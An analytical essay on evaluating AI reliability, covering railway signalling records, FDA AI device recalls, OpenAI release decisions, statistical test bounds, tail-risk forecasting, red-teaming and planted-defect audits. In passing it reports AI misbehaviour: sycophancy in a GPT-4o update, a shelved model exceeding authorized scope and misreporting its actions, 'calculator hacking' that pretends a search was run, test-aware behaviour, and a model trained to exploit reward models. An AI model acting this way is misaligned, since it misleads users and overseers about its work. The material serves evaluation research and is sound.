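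| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Short assumed that the number of interlockings grew steadily from the first installation to the latest known count and stayed there until 2019. SSI began in 1985, so its total is half of 750 times the hours in 22 years, plus 750 times the hours in 12 years. For LockTrac he knew only that the systems controlled over 20,000 signals, so he guessed 50 signals per interlocking. The ERTMS figures came to 900 million hours, but he counted only a third of those hours because trains don't run all day and the source listed vehicles under contract.

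The total is about 81,000 years of running, and Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of a SIL 4 signalling system. Zero accidents would give an accident rate of zero, which is absurd, so he followed a common practice and proceeded as if one had occurred:

accident rate ≈ 1 / (7.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per equipment-hour.

This upper bound is fairly weak, because equipment with exactly that accident rate would have a 37% chance of running for the same number of hours without an accident.

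The standards set limits on unsafe failures, though, and most unsafe failures hurt nobody. A signal may wrongly show green when no other train is near. Short needed the number of failures per accident and had no data on it, so he borrowed a ratio from a different kind of event, trains that pass a red signal. In Britain from 1992 to 2001, such events with the potential to cause an accident happened about 200 times a year, and four accidents resulted. That is about 2,000 events for four accidents, or 500 to one. Allowing for differences between railways, he took the ratio to lie between 100 and 1,000. He rounded the accident rate to 10⁻⁹ and arrived at

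10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per equipment-hour.

That is the range for SIL 2. Short expected his readers to feel let down, and blamed much of the result on missing data. He had found counts for only four of perhaps a dozen or more types of interlocking, and none for axle counters, which detect trains, or for the terminals that connect interlockings to equipment beside the track. He therefore tried a conjecture. Suppose the true number of interlocking-hours is twice what he found, and that for every interlocking there are 25 axle counters and 25 terminals. With still only one assumed accident,

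failure rate ≈ 500 / (4.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 10⁻⁸ per equipment-hour,

which is on the edge of SIL 4.

About 97% of the hours in that last sum belong to axle counters and terminals whose number Short assumed. The sum also counts an hour of a trackside terminal the same as an hour of the interlocking that controls a whole station. If interlockings fail more often than terminals, adding millions of terminal-hours lowers the average failure rate without making any interlocking safer.

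The estimate depends just as much on the ratio of 500. A driver who passes a red signal by mistake may already be braking, while a driver who sees a false green has no reason to slow down. Unsafe signal failures may therefore lead to accidents more often than passed red signals do, which would make the implied failure rate lower. Short had first-hand accounts of three unsafe failures, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. If those were the only ones, and all three involved equipment in his table, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is within SIL 4. The same accident-free record therefore fits rates more than 200 times apart, a gap of more than two integrity levels, depending on what one assumes about unreported failures.

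Short's result is an upper bound on the failure rate, and it is high mainly because the documented exposure is small. It is therefore not evidence that SIL 4 equipment performs like SIL 2. Assuming 500 failures per accident, he would have needed 5 × 10¹⁰ accident-free hours to lower the bound to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, about 70 times what he could document. Short mentions one other such study, a 1996 analysis of US aviation databases by M. Shooman, which suggested fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. He adds that such studies are hard to find.

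Even perfect data on SIL 4 equipment would not show what any single technique contributed, because the makers used dozens of techniques together and Short's rate also includes random hardware failures. Some of the interlockings are older than the European standards by which engineers now judge them. Short included them because, in his view, the standards merely recorded existing good practice. Including them is reasonable for estimating how safe the equipment is, but it weakens any claim that the standards made it safe. The European railway software standard, EN 50128, prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, so a difference between their service records could not be due to its list of software techniques.

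To measure one technique's effect, an analyst needs to compare failure rates between systems that differ in little else. German and Mooney's comparison did not include a failure rate, and Short had a failure rate with nothing to compare it to.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices come closer to this than any other use of machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorized, summaries of the evidence behind them, and a database of recalls. Most of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which does not require manufacturers to test them on patients beforehand. Some manufacturers run clinical studies anyway, so researchers can compare devices that were studied this way with devices that were not.

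*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

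Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices they followed up to August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
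|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw figures are similar to Lee's, with recalls three times as common among devices without a clinical study. But most of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for more than 30 other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, their model predicts a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, a ratio of about 1.3. For devices with missing information, the hazard of recall was 1.39 times as high as for devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk because they require only an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1.

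The strongest predictor of recall was whether a device included hardware. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that are purely software. If makers of pure software publish more clinical studies, this could create a misleading link between having a study and avoiding recall. Hardware would explain the entire raw difference in recall rates only if about 5% of the devices with a study included it, compared with 57% of those without one. A contrast that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

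However, the adjusted ratio may be too low. Ren and colleagues adjusted for, among other things, reports of problems after the device went on sale. If poor validation leads to malfunctions, which lead to reports and then a recall, comparing only devices with similar reports hides some of the harm done by poor validation. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects toward zero to avoid mistaking noise for a signal.

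If the two studies are taken at face value, the benefit of a clinical study is a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Even a factor of 3 is much less than the tenfold step between integrity levels.

The favorable reading also requires that the studies prevented recalls. They may have, by revealing defects that manufacturers then fixed or by keeping bad devices off the market. But careful manufacturers may both run clinical studies and build better devices. In that case, a rule forcing careless manufacturers to run studies would prevent fewer recalls than the comparison suggests.

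Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out that they are mostly voluntary. A manufacturer has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough and tell the FDA. In Lee's data, publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high as those of private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. But these companies may also sell more units and have more staff to track complaints, and so find defects that a small company would miss. If so, some devices have clean records only because few people use or check them.

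The records also provide little evidence about which technique would have helped. Chen and colleagues sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by the manufacturer's stated cause. "Software design" accounted for 42%, and a further 23% were still under investigation. The FDA's categories include labeling mix-ups and storage, but none covers training data or separates a trained model from the code around it. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a check of the training labels, a stress test or an ordinary code review would have prevented a given recall. Some recalls had nothing to do with the model, such as the 27 that Lee and colleagues counted for physical or biochemical hazards.

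"Clinical validation" also covers activities of very different strength. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, an earlier study of the same 903 devices, reports that only four of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study came with details of the study's design. Lee and colleagues distinguished retrospective studies, which use existing patient data, from prospective ones, which follow new patients. A committee would probably rank prospective studies higher. Among recalled devices, however, those with a prospective study averaged 2.0 recalls each, those with a retrospective study 1.9, and those with neither 3.4. These averages leave out devices that were never recalled, so they can't settle whether that ranking is right, but they don't support it.

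### Two release decisions at OpenAI

Developers of general-purpose language models publish nothing comparable to the FDA's recall database, but they sometimes explain individual decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

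OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Its standard evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good. In an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the rest keep the old one, users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were working on related issues. It released the update because of the good evaluation and A/B test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

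The least formal technique did best on this defect. One case can't establish a ranking, since OpenAI does not report how often expert testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine. But the case does show how a test can miss a defect when it relies on the same signal as the training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped to make the model more agreeable. The A/B test also relied partly on those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. In the terms of Littlewood and colleagues, the A/B test had a high miss probability for the sort of defect that the training was likely to introduce.

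OpenAI also found that no single change was clearly at fault. Each had looked beneficial in its own test, and the changes may have caused the defect only in combination. A developer who evaluates changes one at a time can miss such a defect, however good the evaluations are.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026 and decided the other way, confirming on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, the following month (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorized and one of how it reported the actions it had taken during a task.

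Service records can't show whether the evaluations of GPT-6.1 Astra were right, because the public never used the model. If they were right, they removed all the risk it would have posed to the public, which is more than any test achieved for GPT-4o. Otherwise, OpenAI gave up a useful model unnecessarily. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports test results for the next models, but their performance in use won't show how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved.

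Judging evaluations by incidents alone can give a false impression of how good they are. The sycophancy update led to a public failure that everyone could trace to a gap in the tests, which would count against evaluations. The shelved model led to no failures, so it would add nothing in their favor.

### Failures that never reach the record

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share *p* of a developer's new models have a serious defect, that an evaluation misses the defect with probability *a*, and that the developer shelves every model in which it finds one. Among the models that reach the public, the share with the defect is

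*pa* / (1 − *p*(1 − *a*)).

With *p* = 10% and *a* = 20%, this is about 2.2%. But a developer whose models have the defect only 2.2% of the time, and whose evaluation never finds anything, would release models with the same record. Even unlimited service data on the released models would therefore not be enough to distinguish an evaluation that removes most of the risk from one that removes none.

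The missing information is in the developers' own files. If the first developer built 100 models, it shelved eight and released two with the defect. Anyone with these numbers could calculate that the evaluation missed two of the ten defective models, or 20%. This works only if the shelved models really were defective and both defective models that were released are discovered. If users notice only one of those two, the evaluation appears to have missed one in nine, or 11%. Unreported failures therefore make the technique that missed them look more effective than it is.

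European railways reported just under 500 unsafe signalling failures a year between 2011 and 2015, according to Short, but the published totals do not separate electronic equipment from older kinds. He thinks suppliers and railway operators keep detailed records that they are unlikely to publish, for valid reasons, and that even these are probably incomplete. Electronic faults often come and go, and if nobody sees a signal wrongly show green for a minute, nobody will record it. The problem is worse for trained models, because a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. If an AI device wrongly marks a scan as clear, the patient may not learn of the mistake for years, and the doctor who finds the tumor may have no reason to think of the device.

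Service records also take time to build up, and models may not stay the same for long enough. Britain's railways have relied on the SSI interlocking since 1985, whereas OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year of its launch. The April update showed that a single update can change the model's behavior in important ways. Thomas argued that after any modification, engineers should repeat the whole safety assessment except for the parts they can prove unnecessary. By that rule, a good record for one version of a model would count for very little in assessing the next. He also wanted standards to stop accepting "proven in use" as an argument for ready-made components.

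The heavy use of language models partly makes up for this. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. If each of them asked only one question, a failure that occurs once in a million answers would happen 500 times in a week. Failure rates that would take decades to observe in signalling equipment could therefore show up in days, if somebody can recognize the failures. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within about three days because it affected so many conversations. The company did not say how many, so even this well-documented case yields no failure rate.

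A company that has released a series of models could also use records to check an evaluation, by comparing each model's score with its failure rate in use. If models with worse scores failed more often, that would be some reason to trust the evaluation, and the size of the difference would help to estimate how much a better score lowers the failure rate. The comparison would be hardest for the evaluations that developers take most seriously, because they would not have released any model that scored very badly.

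Regulators, unlike developers, can decide who has to use a technique and when. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA might require prospective studies, or grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. If the FDA introduced such a rule one medical specialty at a time, analysts could compare devices cleared shortly before and after it took effect in each, using the specialties not yet covered to check for other changes. Careful manufacturers would no longer be the only ones with studies, so the comparison would come much closer to measuring the effect of the studies themselves. With recalls as rare as they are now, the comparison would still need many hundreds of devices to detect even a threefold difference in recall rates.

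## What evaluations can establish by sampling

Service records come too late to inform the decision to release a system. Testers can estimate its failure rate beforehand by treating an evaluation as a sample from the operational profile and counting the failures. This works the same way for trained models and conventional programs, and testers can compare the estimate directly with the limit for an integrity level.

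### The bound from tests without failure

Suppose a model fails on a random input with probability *p*. It then passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, such a clean run is unlikely, so testers who see one can reject every value of *p* that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

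Now take logarithms of both sides. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence and about 4.6/*n* at 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, a chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure may still fail up to 300 times per million requests.

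| Level | Failures per demand below | Clean tests needed (95%) | Clean tests needed (99%) | Failures per hour below | Clean hours needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives rounded versions of these figures. The hourly targets are much harder to meet, since 300,000 hours is 34 years and 300 million hours is about 34,000 years. Testers running a thousand copies in parallel would still need 34 years for SIL 4. They would need less than two weeks for SIL 1, but would miss any failure that develops only after a copy has run for months.

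Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, ask for ten times as many hours at SIL 1, to show a rate at the strict end of that level, but no more at SIL 4. They also propose counting a model's errors against the system's allowance for random failures. If the model may use only half of that allowance, testers need twice as many failure-free tests.

A single failure does not rule out a safety integrity level (SIL). For SIL 2, 473 tests with one failure provide as much evidence as 299 with none. But if developers respond to the failure by retraining, they have a new model and must restart the test count.

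*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Whether that is right depends on how good such software usually is. Suppose that one model in ten is flawless and the others have a failure rate exactly at the limit, which narrowly misses the target. Of 1,000 models, all 100 flawless ones would pass the tests, and so would 5% of the other 900, or 45. Nearly a third of the models that pass would therefore miss the target.

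The on-demand figures also make any system in constant use look safer than it is, because IEC intends them only for rarely used functions. A model that failed on one request in 10,000 and answered a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) does a similar calculation for image recognition. A system that classifies ten images a second needs an accuracy of 0.99999997 to make only one error in 1,000 hours, the most lenient aviation target the paper lists. The best image classifiers of the time misclassified more than one image in a hundred. Lohn acknowledges that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently.

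### Drawing the tests as users would

The bound holds only for the distribution of inputs that testers sampled. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution in future use must be identical, and they give an example of how a merely similar one can cause trouble. Some critical programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches them into a maintenance mode. An engineer who doesn't know about this mode may adopt such a program because of its long, clean record. If the combination never came up in the old setting but occasionally does in the new one, the program will fail whenever the combination occurs.

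Small changes of wording can have a similar effect on a language model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests and had another model reword each one 25 times, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

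Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to sample directly from real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations at a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out business accounts, coding work and conversations with file attachments.

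Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, the latest of the four models, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. That error is larger than the step from one integrity level to the next. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

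Outsiders have no access to such conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about eleven of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to work with tools, which is rare in WildChat. The age and origin of the test inputs therefore mattered far more for some failures than for others.

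Tests also stop resembling use if they leak into the training data. Suppose the model has memorized the answers to a share *c* of the *n* test items. It will pass those whatever its real failure rate, so only (1 − *c*)*n* tests count, and the bound rises to 3/((1 − *c*)*n*). If half of 10,000 items have leaked, a run with no failures is consistent with up to 600 failures per million requests instead of 300. Testers seldom know *c*, but they can look for signs of leakage by writing new items of the same kind and checking whether the model does worse on them. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

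### Many answers to few questions

Each test must also be independent of the others. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and can show 100 million hours without failure. They object that an operating system's behavior depends on what has happened since it started. Only a whole run, from start-up to shutdown with all its inputs, could count as a trial, and practically no two runs are alike.

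A long session with an AI agent poses the same problem, because everything the agent has read and done so far affects its next step. If testers observe 10,000 actions across 100 sessions without a failure, they have only 100 independent trials. The bound is 3% per session, and they can't convert it to 0.03% per action.

Angell and colleagues' main experiment shows that a single answer to a request can be an incomplete test of a model. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first sampling one answer per request and then 10,000 per request.

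| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in how the model chose words as well as in the number of tries. It always chose the most likely next word for the single answer, but chose with some randomness for the 10,000 answers. Most of the increase must still come from repetition, since a request with a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer on each try has a 63% chance of getting at least one over 10,000 tries.

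Both columns can be correct, because they apply to different users. Most people ask once, so requests with a tiny chance of a harmful answer barely raise the failure rate they experience. An attacker can keep asking until the model gives a harmful answer. To bound the risk from attackers, testers would have to count a whole attack as one trial, with as many attempts, rewordings and tools as a real attacker would have. This also applies to tests of what a model can do. If a model fails to write working malicious code on the first attempt, testers have learned little about whether a more persistent user could get it to.

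However, collecting more answers to each request doesn't make up for testing too few requests. Angell and colleagues collected over three million answers from each model, but to only 313 requests, so a model might behave quite differently on a type of request they didn't include.

### Judging the answers

The failure rate *p* includes failures the judge misses. If the judge misses a share *m* of all failures, *n* tests with no observed failures show only that *p* is below about 3/((1 − *m*)*n*), so missing half the failures doubles the bound. If the judge can't recognize a particular kind of failure at all, no number of tests can bound its rate.

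Errors in the reference answers can make a model look worse or better than it is. If 1% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model will seem to fail about 100 times in 10,000 tests. People can recheck those 100 cases and correct the reference answers. They are much less likely to recheck cases where the model's answer matches the reference, so they will miss any mistake that the model shares with whoever wrote the reference answers. Shared mistakes may well occur if both relied on the same sources. An evaluation can support SIL 3 only if these mistakes are much rarer than one in a thousand.

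Open-ended conversations have no answer key, and testers usually have another model judge them. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after each release, which makes the comparison fair but hides some errors. If a grader misses 90% of one kind of failure both times, the forecast may match the measured rate exactly even though both are a tenth of the true rate.

Some failures are also hard to recognize from the answer alone. A reply may sound confident even though the model's written reasoning shows it was unsure. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the errors in their forecasts of concealed uncertainty grew about threefold. For misbehavior in general, the average error rose only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

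### Keeping the system fixed

A bound applies to the system that testers examined, under the conditions they used. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Nobody had recorded this part of the environment because nobody had known it mattered.

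Developers constantly change the setup around a language model, for example by editing its standing instructions or connecting new tools. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehavior varied more while a model was in service than between one model and the next. Changes in the instructions and in what people use the model for may each explain part of this variation.

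Choosing among versions also weakens the bound. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of a clean run, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the developer reports only that one, its clean record is very weak evidence that its failure rate is below the limit. Testing the chosen version again on a fresh set of tests would solve the problem.

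### Getting more from each test

Showing by plain sampling that a risk is below one in n takes about 3n tests, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million. Several groups have added assumptions to try to establish lower limits than sampling alone can.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell *i* they estimate the probability *u*ᵢ that an input from actual use falls into it and the probability *λ*ᵢ that the model misclassifies an input from it. The overall failure probability is then

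*λ* = *u*₁*λ*₁ + *u*₂*λ*₂ + *u*₃*λ*₃ + …

They make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, and assume that every input within a cell has the same correct label. The label of one photograph then also applies to thousands of slightly altered copies, which testers can generate with little effort.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, applied the method to a toy problem in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. With 62,500 cells, they put the failure probability at 0.49%, although the model had misclassified 1.8% of ordinary test points. They take the difference as a sign that the model is robust to small changes in its inputs. But it may also come from how they handle cells without a labeled example. They treat the model's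 majority answer in such a cell as correct, so if the model gets the whole cell wrong, they count no errors.

Photographs are harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues compress each photograph into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and examine only a random sample of cells. They also assume that the available data are distributed as they would be in use, though they concede that developers usually balance their training data across categories.

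Angell and colleagues instead alter a model's internal activations to push it toward harmful answers, so that rare failures become common. They draw answers from the altered model and correct for the change by counting each harmful answer *x* as *P*(*x*)/*R*(*x*) of a failure, where *P*(*x*) is the answer's probability under the original model and *R*(*x*) is its probability under the altered one. With 500 answers per request, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling.

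The check on these estimates used 10,000 ordinary answers per request, so it does not reach much below one in 10,000. For one request, the reported probability is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to confirm by sampling. If the altered model's harmful answers differ from those the original would give, a sample from it may contain none of the original's failures, which would make the estimate too low.

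### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how a model will respond to questions worse than any they have tested. They start from a question's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. They convert it into a score,

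*ψ* = −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)),

and assume that for large *n* the score rises in a straight line with ln *n*. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it to larger *n*.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) by the same factor. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. Testers could therefore predict a serious failure without having seen one.

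To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four of Anthropic's models were to answer with one particular sentence of instructions. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

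The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method therefore works well most of the time but occasionally fails badly, and there is no way to tell in advance which forecasts will fail.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would get such an answer more than half the time. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and the test questions always came from the same source as the questions they made forecasts about. Extrapolating from 1,000 questions to a billion would span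 six orders of magnitude, and users would change their habits in the meantime.

### Why stress tests yield no rate

Red-teaming and stress tests are forms of debug testing, which may find far more defects than a random sample without making a system more reliable. Testers choose the inputs for their difficulty, so the failure rate in these tests also does not estimate the failure rate in use.

An evaluation may not show whether a new model is safer than the old one. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of these prompts that led to unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5.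 The challenging prompts correctly showed whether the rate had risen or fallen in 7 of these cases, and simulated conversations did so in 12.

Stress tests are still necessary for finding rare catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing it, while a red team that knows where to look might find it in an afternoon. To estimate the failure rate from that finding, testers would also need to know how often users send such inputs.

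### The levels within reach

For functions that work on demand, sampling alone can support SIL 1 and, with care, SIL 2. Experts can check a few hundred answers by hand. Testers can also add a safety margin. To allow for a fivefold error in the forecast, which is at the upper end of what was typical for OpenAI's simulations, they need about 1,500 tests without a failure for SIL 2. Ladkin and Littlewood, however, see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone from SIL 2 upward.

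With the same margin, SIL 3 takes about 15,000 clean tests. That is realistic for a model that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the factory controls the inputs and can measure each part to find the correct answer. The same result is much less convincing for a chatbot, whose users can ask anything. SIL 4 would take 150,000 clean tests. Testers could run that many quickly, but they would also have to show that undetected failures and differences from real use add less than one failure in 10,000, and a single error like the one over calculator hacking would invalidate the claim.

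For continuous use, testers need a large fleet, or a simulator they have good reason to trust, to show that a system meets even SIL 1. They cannot show that it meets a higher level before release without other evidence.

Sampling can also help grade other techniques, because testers can measure the failure rate before and after developers apply one. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests and a technique cuts that rate tenfold, enough for one integrity level. With 30,000 random requests each time, testers would expect about 30 failures before and 3 after. They could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the true reduction was between threefold and fiftyfold. To establish that a technique is worth a whole level, they would need several times as many tests, or a model that initially fails more often.

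## Experiments that plant defects in models

To measure how often a technique misses defects, researchers need to know which defects a model has. One way to know is to plant them. Researchers train a known flaw into a model, give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and count how many find it. By giving investigators different tools, researchers can also compare evaluations with interpretability checks on the same defects, which they can't do with service records or random sampling.

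The railway signalling experiment had the same design, with planted faults and two groups of students. In machine learning, researchers first used it on image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on spurious cues and tested whether explanations of the classifiers' answers exposed those cues. The explanations were of little use to people who did not already know which cue to look for. Casper and colleagues planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model give a particular wrong answer. Tools that highlight the important parts of an image often missed the trigger even when it was in the image. Since 2025, audits of language models have largely replaced these experiments. In an audit, investigators can question the model, follow up leads and combine tools, much as developers do before a release.

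### A hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a blind audit of a language model. They had trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They had also used invented documents to teach it that reward models favor odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Four teams of researchers looked for anything concerning. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

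*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective, and that the team that failed could only send messages. This is weak evidence that tools for inspecting a model's internals help. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be this team. The other three could also search the training data for suspicious documents, which requires no interpretability.

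*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) includes sparse autoencoders among its tools. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An investigator may then notice that a feature labeled "flattery" is active when nobody has asked for flattery.

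People can play this game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an AI agent that played instead. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. At the single-agent rate, four independent runs would include at least one correct answer 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If the researchers ran many more than four, the correct answer was probably often among the findings, and the hard part was recognizing it.

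Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to winning. But it had developed the agent on the same game, so the agent may do worse on other models. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, so outsiders can repeat the audit.

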